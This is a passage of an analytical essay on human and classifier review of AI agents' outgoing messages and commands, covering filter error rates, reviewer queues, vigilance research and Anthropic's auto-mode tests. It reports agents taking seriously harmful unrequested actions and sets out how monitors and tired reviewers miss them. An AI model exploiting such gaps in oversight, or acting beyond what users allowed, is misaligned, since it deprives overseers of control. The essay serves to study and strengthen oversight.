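False alarms fill most of the queue in every row because harmless messages outnumber bad ones by 999 to one. Even a filter that misjudges a very small share of harmless messages will flag more of them than there are bad messages. The share of false alarms grows as bad messages become rarer. If only ten of the 100,000 were bad, the two-stage filter would still flag about 400 harmless messages, and only about one flagged message in 49 would be bad.

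The second stage cuts the queue from about 8,580 messages to about 480, and the review share *f* from 8.6% to 0.5%. At a minute a message, that is eight hours of reading instead of 143. It also lets out ten more bad messages. For each of those ten, the clerk is spared about 800 harmless messages, or about 13 hours of work. An organisation protecting its bargaining position might gladly accept that trade-off, while one protecting informants might hire the extra readers. Yerazunis and colleagues observe that choosing the balance is often more a political or psychological matter than a technical one.

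Adding the second stage may even stop more bad messages overall, because the clerk may read a shorter queue more carefully. The gate stops 0.934 × *d* of the bad messages with the first stage alone and 0.83 × *d* with both, where *d* is the clerk's detection rate. Adding the second stage therefore stops more bad messages if the shorter queue raises her detection rate by more than about an eighth, for example from 60% to over 67.5%. With the miss rates for generated data theft, a rise of about 4% is enough.

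For a clerk working alone, that threshold seems easy to meet, since she would have little more than three seconds for each message in the longer queue. But if a well-staffed team already catches more than 89% of the bad messages in the longer queue, even perfect reading of the shorter one cannot make up for the bad messages that the second stage lets through.

### Misses that never reach a desk

False alarms are also more likely to be noticed than misses. When the filter flags the draft about bolt holes, the clerk has to read it, and she can complain to whoever maintains the word list. When the filter passes the sentence about 14 March, the message looks ordinary in the log. The manufacturer may learn of the mistake only if the supplier refuses to lower its price, and even then would struggle to trace the refusal to that sentence. The people who adjust the filter therefore hear mostly about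 false alarms, which presumably pushes them to loosen it over time.

Trial runs have the same bias. Oliver explains how an agency can load the New Zealand rules in audit mode before enforcing them. This should help the agency find ordinary emails that the rules would wrongly stop, but emails that they would wrongly pass match no rule, so they do not stand out.

Reading a random sample of the passed messages would eventually expose some misses, but very slowly when bad messages are rare. With both stages, about 99,500 of the 100,000 messages pass unread, including 17 bad ones, or roughly one in 5,900. An auditor who read 1,000 of them would have about a one in six chance of finding any bad ones. Reading a 10% sample, the example rate in the EDPS checklist, would take about 166 hours at a minute per message and turn up one or two bad messages. That is more reading than the clerk would have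 had without the second stage.

The auditor would do better to concentrate on messages that the first stage flagged and the second stage cleared. About one in 780 of those is bad, so the auditor would find over seven times as many misses per hour of reading, but would still not find the seven bad messages that the first stage passed.

Seeded tests can measure the filter with much less effort, provided the organisation inserts the bad messages before the filter. A test message placed directly in the clerk's queue measures only *d*. She could catch every test message while 17 bad messages a day went out without reaching her.

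Even well-placed tests can miss kinds of failure that their test messages don't cover. Anthropic's full filter missed 5.7% of the generated data thefts but 17% of the real overreaching actions. The two sets contain different kinds of bad action, so the gap isn't due only to one set being real and the other generated. Still, an organisation that had tested only with the generated set would have had little warning of the model's most common mistake on real work, which was to identify the danger but treat the user as having agreed to it.

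## How many messages a team of reviewers can clear

The two-stage filter flags about 480 messages. Reviewing them would fill one clerk's eight-hour day at a minute per message, or five clerks' days at five minutes per message.

It is hard to find out which is closer to the truth for a guard. Logicon's specification, Smith's paper and the current US, Australian and New Zealand rules describe what a reviewer must do but give no review times from real operation. Smith's average delivery times of under a minute are for a guard with no human reviewer. Agencies may have better figures they have not released.

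The best substitutes come from the release of statistics from a store of medical records and of documents from government archives. In both, a trained person decides whether something may go out, and nobody can fully undo a wrong release. But the items are often longer than a pump order, and a delay doesn't stop an assembly line. The figures are therefore a better guide to how long careful reading takes than to how fast a clerk under pressure would work.

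### Ten minutes of reading, two days of waiting

OpenSAFELY is a British platform on which researchers analyse patients' health records without seeing the records themselves. Their tables and graphs stay on the platform until trained checkers approve them, because even a summary table can identify someone with a rare disease. According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), researchers first check their own results and fill in a form explaining each file. Two checkers then mark each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. The FORSCOM Screener had no "approved subject to change" grade. With it, the purchasing clerk could ask for the sentence about 14 March to be removed without rejecting the order, though she would have to look at the draft again.

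Between August and October 2022, OpenSAFELY reviewers logged the time they spent on 75 requests. According to the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023), about 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% less than 30. The median request to the service had five files, so a rough estimate is two minutes a file. No more than about one in 20 requests took 30 to 40 minutes, but these used just over 30% of all the reviewers' time. A manager who planned staffing around the typical review would therefore hire too few people.

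Researchers waited far longer than the reading took. The service answered 49% of requests within two days and 91% within seven, which was its target. Workload can't be the main reason for the wait, because by late 2022 the service was receiving only a little over 40 requests a month. With two checkers spending 15 minutes each on a request, that is about 20 hours of reading a month. Presumably the checkers had other jobs and fitted the reviews around them. The pump order would also be delayed if the clerk opened her queue only twice a day, however quickly she read.

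### Half a minute a page

US declassification reviewers work on a much larger scale. Under an executive order, classified records of permanent historical value are declassified after 25 years unless a reviewer finds a reason to exempt them, and agencies have traditionally read them page by page. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president, reported in *The Declassification System* (2012) that one full-time employee can review ten four-drawer filing cabinets a year. The Information Security Oversight Office's *2005 Declassification Report* counts 2,500 pages to the cubic foot. If a cabinet holds six to eight cubic feet, one employee can review 150,000 to 200,000 pages a year.

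Dividing the number of pages the government reviews by its review staff gives a rough check. Agencies reviewed about 102 million pages in fiscal 2016, according to infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017). The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) has the nearest staff count, from eight years later, and lists the equivalent of 483 full-time employees on the three most similar kinds of review.

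As the US Justice Department prepared in January 2026 to publish its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, its lawyers had to black out anything that could identify a victim. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ’s Epstein Files Staffing Surge Beset by ‘Very Rocky Start’* (2026), relying on unnamed insiders, reports that the department's Criminal Division assigned 232 people and required each to review 1,000 pages a day. More than two thirds fell short. On 8 January the division got through just over 200,000 pages.

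| Basis | Pages per reviewer per day | Seconds per page |
|---|---|---|
| Public Interest Declassification Board's ten cabinets a year | 650–870 | 33–44 |
| Agencies' 2016 output divided by 2024 staff | 920 | 31 |
| Justice Department, 8 January 2026 | 860 | 33 |
| Justice Department quota | 1,000 | 29 |

These calculations assume 230 working days a year and eight hours of reading a day. The results agree more closely than I would expect from such rough inputs, but large reviews do seem to take about half a minute a page. At an ordinary reading speed, that is enough time for roughly 120 words, much less than a full typed page. Reviewers must be skimming, or the files must contain many duplicates and nearly empty pages, and probably both are true.

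The State Department's cables are a closer match for agent-to-agent messages, because they are messages too, sent between Washington and overseas posts. Three officials said in FedScoop's *The Department of State's pilot project approach to AI adoption* that about six reviewers had 112,000 to 133,000 classified cables to review each year. To read them all, each reviewer would have had to clear roughly 80 to 95 a day, at five to six minutes each, and in most years the team fell short. At that pace, 480 flagged messages a day would take at least five people.

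### Why messages wait before the team is full

Even a team with enough hours in the day keeps messages waiting. Two drafts may arrive together, or the clerk may have to phone the legal department about one while six more pile up behind it. How long the wait becomes depends on utilisation, the share of the reviewers' time that incoming work would fill:

utilisation = arrival rate × review time ÷ number of reviewers

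If 27 messages an hour arrive for one clerk and each takes two minutes, she has 54 minutes of work in every hour, so her utilisation is 90%.

The simplest model has one reviewer who takes messages in order. Messages arrive at random, and review times vary, with many short ones and a few long ones. In that model,

mean time from arrival to decision = review time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

At 90% utilisation, a new message has on average nine others ahead of it, including the one the clerk is reviewing. Those nine take 18 minutes to review and the new message takes two, for a total of 20 minutes. The table gives the same total at other loads, also assuming two-minute reviews. The last column is for a task that needs five approvals, one after another.

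| Utilisation | Messages per hour | Average number ahead | Mean time for one message | Mean time for five crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 1 | 4 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 24 | 4 | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 90% | 27 | 9 | 20 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 95% | 28.5 | 19 | 40 minutes | 200 minutes |

Between the last two rows, traffic rises by less than 6%, but the wait doubles. The clerk is idle for six minutes an hour at 90% and for three at 95%, and she can catch up after a burst only during that idle time.

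An order can easily need five crossings. The purchasing agent might ask for a price, answer a question about flange sizes, request a discount, accept a delivery date and confirm. If it needs the supplier's reply before it can write each new message, the waits add up. At 90% load the order spends an average of 100 minutes at the gate, including ten minutes of reading. Some orders take much longer, since in this model about one message in 20 takes an hour or more to get through.

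A shared queue greatly reduces delays. If ten clerks take messages from one queue and are each 90% busy, the standard formula for several reviewers gives a mean of just over three minutes to clear a message, instead of 20 with separate queues, because a message waits only when all ten are occupied. But this works only if any clerk can judge any message. Only someone who knows about the price talks can spot the problem with 14 March, and there may be only one such clerk. Logicon's FORSCOM guard lost the advantage of a shared queue because it assigned each user to a particular Screener, which created several one-person queues.

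Real waits are also likely to be longer than the model predicts. Agents may send messages in bursts, which lengthens the wait at any given load. If they also send messages through the night and the clerk works eight hours, the hourly arrival rate in the formula is the whole day's messages divided by eight, and a draft written at six in the evening waits until morning even if her queue is empty.

### When more arrives than reviewers can read

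The formula no longer applies once utilisation reaches 100%, because the queue never reaches a stable length. If 33 messages an hour arrive for a clerk who can read 30, the backlog grows by three an hour, or 24 in an eight-hour shift. The organisation can let messages wait, add reviewers, spend less time on each message or review fewer of them.

Letting messages wait helps with a temporary surge, but not when more messages keep arriving than reviewers can clear. Published averages can also make a backlog look milder than it is. The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports 267 full-time staff working on freedom-of-information requests, with more than 15,000 new requests a year, more than 20,000 pending, and an average processing time of 190 days. In a stable queue, the number pending equals the arrival rate times the average time in the queue, so these figures imply an average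 of about 16 months, not six. One likely explanation is that the 190 days covers only finished requests, while the hardest ones are still pending. A message gate's log would understate delays in the same way if it recorded waiting times only for messages that had received a decision.

Adding reviewers increases capacity, but the number needed rises in proportion to the traffic. The Public Interest Declassification Board described one intelligence agency that was accumulating a petabyte of classified records every 18 months, equivalent to about 20 million filing cabinets. The board calculated that the agency would need two million employees to review that petabyte by hand in one year. Spreading the work over 18 months would still require about 1.3 million. New reviewers also take time to prepare, and OpenSAFELY's checkers have to pass an exam. New Zealand's rules deliberately keep the list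 of people who may approve releases short.

The Epstein review had more people but less time per page. More than 500 Justice Department staff did the first reading, and 40 specialised lawyers rechecked a sample, according to the department's *Letter to Congress* (2026). The department released nearly 3.5 million pages and warned that reviewers had probably applied redactions inconsistently. Within days it withdrew several thousand documents and media files after lawyers complained of exposed names, bank details and photographs (Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo, 2026, *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files*). The deputy attorney general put the errors at ".001 percent of all the materials", which would be about 35 pages, far fewer than the department withdrew.

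Haste can't explain all of those failures. In some files, a double click brought up the text under the black bars, a software problem that a slower reader might also have missed. But reporters also found names blacked out in one copy of a document and left visible in another, as one would expect when hundreds of people each review part of the files at half a minute a page.

Some organisations try to make each decision simpler. Britain's Office for National Statistics has two people independently check every result that researchers take out of its secure data service, which supports more than 800 projects, according to DARE UK's *SOAR*. It has tested a semi-automated checking tool to reduce this work. As requests grew in number and complexity, the office also replaced three levels of clearance with one, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024).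 Neither account gives a measurement of any time saved.

Reviewing fewer items saves the most time. The US National Declassification Center opened in January 2010 to clear a backlog of about 400 million pages. By August 2013, 278 million pages had passed its quality check, according to infoDOCKET's *New from NARA National Declassification Center Issues Seventh Report* (2013). An article on Federal News Network put the center's pace at 30,000 to 50,000 pages a day. Even at the higher rate, 278 million pages would take about 24 years. Most of the backlog did not get a full reading at this stage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Declassification of the Historical Backlog* explains that the records were going through "declassification processing" and only a minority went on to "declassification review". Dividing the pages cleared by the number of staff would therefore greatly overstate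 how fast they read.

The State Department's cable reviewers also read selectively, starting with the cables most likely to need protection. Under the 25-year rule, any cable they don't read becomes declassified, so a shortage of reviewers lets secrets out. With a guard, a shortage causes delay instead, because unread messages stay inside.

In 2023 the department gave the first pass to software trained on its reviewers' past decisions. Perspectives on History (2023) reports that, of the 121,536 cables from 1998, the software marked 72,891 for declassification and 1,427 for continued protection, and left 47,218 undecided. People read the undecided cables, check every decision to withhold and sample the decisions to release. In a test on the previous year's cables, 99.29% of the software's decisions to declassify and 81.43% of its decisions to withhold matched the human reviewers' decisions.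 The test would not reveal a mistake that the software and the reviewers had both made.

By 2024 the department estimated that the software had cut human reading by 80%. But annual volume is expected to pass 650,000 cables by 2030, according to Perspectives on History. Reading a fifth of those would mean reading 130,000 cables a year, about the number that six people could not finish before the software arrived. A State Department official quoted by Federal News Network (2026) expects a fivefold rise in cable work and says that without AI "we simply can't keep up". On these figures, the department will need better software or more reviewers to keep pace.

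### Code review since 2025

Software companies have had a similar problem with AI-written code. When a programmer proposes a change to shared code, known as a pull request, a colleague usually reads and approves it before it goes in. AI tools have made these changes much quicker to write, but the colleague still has to read them.

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, studied more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Dubach reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that teams using AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and that the average request was 154% larger. Together, that is about five times as much code to check. Review time rose by 91%. If that figure is per pull request, reviewers spent about a quarter less time on the same amount of code, and even less if it includes time when nobody was reading.

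The company's March 2026 data, from 22,000 developers, show a sharper change. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that as teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median review time rose by 441.5% and the wait for a first review roughly doubled. A review that used to take two hours would now take nearly eleven. The extra time may not mean closer reading, because a pull request can sit half-read for most of it. Nijat's *PR Review Time Is Up 441%* reports that teams also merged 31% more pull requests without any review, because reviewers could not keep pace. That cause is plausible, but these teams were merging more pull requests overall, so unless the 31% refers to the share that went unreviewed, it may only reflect the higher volume.

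One colleague can now produce more in a day than another can comfortably check. Epoch AI examined the work of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. On 8% of the days they contributed in the second quarter of 2026, they merged work that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI. The share was 2% a year earlier. Language models estimated these times, and Epoch treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved.

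Reviewers also leave agents' work until later. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) covers 8.1 million pull requests, and in the slowest 40% of organisations a request waits more than 16 hours before anyone starts reviewing it. *Agentic AI PRs sit in the review queue 5.3x longer* quotes LinearB figures showing that requests written by agents wait 5.3 times as long as those written without AI, and AI-assisted requests 2.47 times as long. The article takes the wait as a sign that reviewers spend more time evaluating the code, but the wait ends when the evaluation begins. It seems more likely that reviewers put off requests they expect to be large or hard to follow. The simple queue model leaves this out, because its reviewer takes messages in order. A clerk who can choose the order may leave the drafts that need the most thought until the end of her shift.

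Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found no human reviewer for 44.3% of 230 agent-written changes that went into established projects on the code-hosting site GitHub in May and June 2026. Changes from Cursor, a coding tool, had a human reviewer in 87.5% of cases and took a median of 4.3 hours to go in. For OpenAI's Codex, the figures were 38.7% and 11 minutes. The samples for individual tools are small, and people may use the tools for different kinds of work. Some changes without a reviewer may still have been checked by the programmer who ran the agent. But that programmer wanted the change to go in, just as the people who approved their own email for Smith's guard wanted it to go out.

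## How well reviewers catch bad messages as volume grows

A reviewer who has time to read every message can still miss bad ones. Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since the 1940s, mostly with people who watch dials or search pictures. People miss more when they have been watching for a long time and when the target is rare, and they tend to accept what a machine suggests. All three effects would lower the clerk's detection rate, *d*, but growing traffic doesn't make all of them worse. If ten times as many messages arrive with the same mix, bad ones are no rarer, but the messages come faster and she may spend longer reading.

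### The fall after half an hour

In the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth published his results in 1948. Shalev describes the test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved round a plain white dial, one step a second, and participants had to report each time it skipped a step. It did so 12 times in 20 minutes, so about one movement in 100 was a target.

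Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. People who took the break recovered completely.

Many later experiments found a similar fall. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, redraws curves from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other. A drop of that size would weaken a release gate, but a good reviewer would still catch many bad messages.

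The fall may not carry over to release review. Mackworth's skip lasted only a moment, so anyone who looked away missed it. A message stays on the screen until the clerk decides, as a scan does for a radiologist. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* warns of this difference between the two kinds of task. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not fall over time when the signal stays in view. Experiments with more complicated tasks have had mixed results. People who monitored between 6 and 36 sources got little or no worse over several hours, although they missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, people who monitored three displays began to get worse from the first signal.

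How fast items arrive is more relevant to a growing queue. Even when the share of targets stays the same, people catch fewer targets at 30 items a minute than at five, and their performance usually declines faster over the session. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites researchers who consider arrival rate probably the most powerful feature of these tasks. The clerk with 14 seconds for each message would handle only about four a minute, but judging a message takes much more thought than noticing a brighter flash, so the laboratory rates don't transfer directly.

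A reviewer can catch fewer bad messages for two reasons. She may become worse at telling bad messages from harmless ones, or she may want more evidence before she holds a message. In signal detection theory, a statistical account of such decisions, the first is a loss of sensitivity and the second is a stricter criterion. Reviews of the early experiments mostly found a stricter criterion. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority, and researchers still disagree.

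To choose a remedy, an organisation can look for the reason a clerk is missing more bad messages by comparing seeded tests with the ordinary log. If she catches fewer seeded messages late in the day and also holds fewer harmless ones, she has probably become reluctant to hold anything or has stopped reading. If she catches fewer seeded messages but holds as many harmless ones as before, she has become worse at telling bad messages from harmless ones, and a rest may help more than a change in how her manager treats delays.

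### When bad messages are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published the founding experiment on rare targets in 2005. Participants searched pictures somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Wolfe and his colleagues proposed that people who find nothing in picture after picture give up each search sooner.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. They let half the participants change their previous answer while looking at the next picture.

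| Share of targets missed | Target in 50% of pictures | Target in 10% | Target in 2% |
|---|---|---|---|

| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had noticed many of the rare targets but had pressed the "nothing there" key too quickly, out of habit. That is encouraging for release review, because a guard could hold each approved message until the reviewer has decided on the next one, and let her withdraw the approval in the meantime. The FORSCOM guard's second keystroke also let the Screener reconsider, but only before moving on to the next message. Confirming every decision can also become a habit.

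Hasty keystrokes explain only some misses. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 people searching for letters. Without any intervention, the searchers missed 32% of the targets. In more than half of those cases they had never looked at the target, so a chance to correct the last answer would not have helped. In the pump example, the clerk might read a harmless opening and approve the draft without reaching the sentence about 14 March.

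*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but on average they were no worse at telling targets from other items. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The true effect may be smaller than the combined figure, because smaller studies reported more extreme results, which can happen when journals favour striking findings. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons had enough data to include.

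Some studies have found no effect of rarity. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large study in which radiologists were no more likely to miss a disease when it was rare. They note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and read fewer than 100 a day, while their own participants spent under three seconds on each picture. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* also found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. A clerk who reads 480 messages a day at a minute each spends about as long on each item as the radiologists do, but reads nearly five times as many.

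Release review also differs from these experiments because sensitivity is a matter of degree, whereas a picture either contains a hammer or does not. This difference could reverse the effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items along such a scale while one category gradually became rare. People who got no feedback widened that category to include more borderline items, while those who got feedback after every decision narrowed it. Reviewers at a gate seldom learn whether a release did harm. A clerk who rarely sees a bad message might therefore start to hold harmless ones rather than miss more bad ones, protecting the manufacturer's secrets but delaying its pumps.

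If reviewers miss more bad messages when such messages are rare, a more selective filter should help them detect a larger share. About 1% of the queue is bad after the first stage of Anthropic's filter, and about 17% after both stages. Fleck and Mitroff's participants detected 69% of targets when 2% of pictures had one and 81% when 10% did, an increase of about a sixth. The clerk's detection rate would have to rise by only an eighth to make up for the extra bad messages the second stage misses. If rarity affects people judging messages as it affects people searching for tools, the filter and the clerk together would catch more bad messages with the second stage than without it, even if she spent no longer on each message.

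Some kinds of bad message can be very rare even in a queue with plenty of bad messages. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not account for the whole gap. Still, the clerk might catch passwords every day but miss a sentence about a production deadline, which she sees once a year.

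### Trusting the machine, and ceasing to

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on automation bias and argue that the way companies now build agents makes it worse. They say users have to judge long streams of material that arrive faster than they can read, so they fall back on quick rules, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. This is a position paper based on other people's experiments. It gives good reason to expect automation bias when people review agents' messages before release, but it doesn't provide a way to predict how large the bias would be.

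The clerk's bias could also go either way, because an agent has written the draft and submitted it for sending, while a filter has flagged it as suspicious. She will release too much if she trusts the agent and hold too much if she trusts the filter. Mitchell and colleagues also describe anchoring bias, in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A guard could reduce this by showing her the message first and the filter's verdict only after she has made a provisional choice.

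False alarms can reduce trust in the filter. In 2013, attackers installed software on the US retailer Target's network to steal customers' card details. A detection tool raised an alarm, which security staff in Bangalore passed to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) uses the case to introduce a study of analysts who check such alarms. In its survey of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming and four did not.

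An earlier study found that security staff did not regard false alarms as a significant problem. Interviews with 21 practitioners suggest that the disagreement arises partly because most of what outsiders count as false alarms are what analysts call benign triggers. In a benign trigger, the tool correctly matches its rule, but the activity has an innocent explanation. The draft about a 5 mm margin around the bolt holes is a benign trigger for a word list that contains "margin". The clerk may not call it a false alarm, but she still learns from it that flagged messages are usually harmless.

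Alahmadi and colleagues warn that this tedious checking can lead to burnout and eventually desensitisation. Unlike the laboratory experiments, their study draws on people doing real work, often under pressure to close cases. But it records what analysts believe about their tools and does not measure how many real attacks they miss.

### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

The measurement most comparable to release review comes from Anthropic, which sells agents. In August 2026 it made auto mode, which uses the language-model filter described earlier, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the tests behind the decision.

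A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. A classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

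With so many testers, chance cannot explain the low figure. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 16%.

The classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed. It follows that both caught 137 and both missed 110. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about software and AI, notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through auto mode. Adding the testers as a second check would have made little difference, since they refused only about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed.

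If the classifier had only flagged commands for the testers to decide on, as a filter does in a release gate, and the testers had made the same decisions, the two together would have stopped only the 137 commands (13%) that both caught. A flag would probably have made the testers check more carefully, but the result is still a reason to let software block the clearest cases itself and to require more than one click to overrule it.

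Detection also fell as sessions went on. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. If the same rates applied to the clerk, she would stop about 14 when fresh and about four when tired, out of the 83 bad messages that the two-stage filter sends her.

That fall is less certain than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study compares different people rather than the same people early and late. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether it randomized the command's position. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Even if the fall is real, the study can't separate the effects of fatigue, learning that prompts are nearly always harmless, and a general readiness to trust the agent.

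Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. It gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode clearly doesn't block everything, since the filter blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in the company's March tests, but those tests used different actions and an earlier version.

The setting probably made the testers less careful. They had been hired to write code, not to review commands, and the code was not their own, so a mistake would have done them little harm. Reading messages is a release clerk's main task, and her name is in the log. But the commands were clearly dangerous, while the sentence about 14 March looks like ordinary business. So the clerk's detection rate could be well above 13.6% for a leaked password and below it for a bargaining position.

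Anthropic also had a model grade sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Because these sessions were real work, the result partly answers the objection that testers had nothing at stake. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data, so they are not overall rates of harm for either mode.

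### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. Its figure in March was 93%. Neither number shows how carefully anyone reads. If *b* is the share of the queue that is bad, and *h* is the share of harmless messages that the reviewer holds, then

approval rate = 1 − (*b* × *d*) − ((1 − *b*) × *h*)

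A reviewer's approval rate alone doesn't show how well she catches bad messages. If 1% of messages are bad, a reviewer who holds all the bad ones and nothing else approves 99%, and so does one who holds one message in every hundred at random, without reading any. If one message in a thousand is bad, a reviewer who approves 97% may be far too strict, even though that rate looks lax, because she holds about 30 messages in every thousand and at most one of them is bad.

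If the organisation has an independent estimate of *b*, it can use the approval rate to set a ceiling on *d*. The two-stage filter produces a queue of about 480 messages, 83 of them bad. A reviewer who approves 97% of that queue holds about 14 messages, so she catches at most 17% of the bad ones. In the queue from the first stage alone, where about 1% of messages are bad, a reviewer with the same approval rate could be catching every bad message.

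Most permission prompts are probably for safe commands, as Anthropic accepts, so even careful users would approve nearly all of them. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users have become less attentive, or that the agent now proposes fewer commands worth refusing. The swapped command, a seeded test, showed how little protection the approvals gave.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Telling people to concentrate achieves little. Mackworth warned some participants to expect more skips at certain times, and they did no better. Fleck and Mitroff told theirs not to answer "nothing there" automatically, and those who couldn't correct themselves still missed 31% of the rarest targets. Forcing people to slow down doesn't reliably help either. According to Becker and colleagues, people still missed rare targets more often than common ones when experimenters delayed each answer, and when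 they showed people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at. Making reviewers page to the end of every message may therefore help less than designers hope.

**Seeded tests** have the best evidence, though mainly from visual search. In the eye-tracking experiment, Becker and colleagues mixed known targets into the ordinary pictures and told people afterwards where each one was. Detection of the ordinary targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a related approach, in which newly trained airport screeners improved while checking a set of bags with many weapons and stayed better when weapons became rare again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and only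 such bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, though they also raised false alarms.

In another of the Becker experiments, people searched for two kinds of target. When all the seeded items were of one kind, detection of the other kind did not improve. Seeding the clerk's queue with passwords would probably not help her notice the sentence about 14 March. Seeding also adds reading. At the experimental ratio of one seeded item for every three real ones, a queue of 480 messages would need 160 extra, which would take more than two and a half hours to read at a minute each.

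Measuring *d* takes far fewer seeded messages than raising it. Five a day would give 100 results in four working weeks, enough to estimate a detection rate of around 50% to within about ten percentage points. The guard has to block any seeded message that the clerk approves, and the messages have to look like real ones, or she will learn to spot the tests. Many countries require airports to run similar tests, in which X-ray machines project fictitious weapons into images of real bags. In the US, screeners whose monthly scores fall below a standard must take extra training. Somebody also has to collect the results. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a US government audit, charts the percentage of airports that did not report theirs for the fiscal years 2009 to 2014.

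**Breaks and shorter shifts** have a measured benefit in dial-watching tasks. Half an hour's rest restored Mackworth's participants completely. In a 1958 experiment that *The vigilance decrement* describes, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Such interruptions would take up about a tenth of a release team's reading time. Alternating half an hour of reading with half an hour of other work would need twice as many reviewers on the rota, and they may not recover fully if the other work is also reading. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers between tasks to protect their attention. This is a reasonable inference from the research on breaks, but they have not tested it on people supervising agents.

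**A second reviewer** helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each independently catches 75% of bad messages, and either can hold a message, together they catch about 94%. If each catches 13.6%, together they catch 25%. Two clerks who don't know about the price talks will both release the sentence about 14 March, so a second reader from another department may help more than a second one from purchasing. Becker and colleagues report that experiments have given conflicting results on whether double reading offsets the effect of rarity. One of the failed remedies in the list of seven had two people search together rather than read separately. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two readers. An organisation that already uses two readers, as OpenSAFELY does, may therefore not improve detection much by adding seeded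 tests, though it would still need them to measure *d*.

**Separating the reviewer from whoever gains by approval** is supported by a good argument but less direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues observe that an agent's user both wants the task finished and has to oversee it. The testers in Anthropic's study were in that position, as are the people who approve their own email for Smith's mail guard. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* offers some indirect support. People found rare targets faster and more accurately when experimenters rewarded targets unequally than when every target earned the same. But where reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. Paying the clerk a bonus for catching leaks might therefore help without fully offsetting the effect of the many harmless messages she reads in between.

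A manufacturer could test separation directly by giving the same seeded messages to a purchasing clerk whose manager counts delays against her and to a reviewer in another department who knows as much about the price talks but has no stake in the order. It would also need to compare how many harmless messages each of them holds, because a reviewer who loses nothing by a delay has less reason to let anything through.

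## Why people and organisations go round the review

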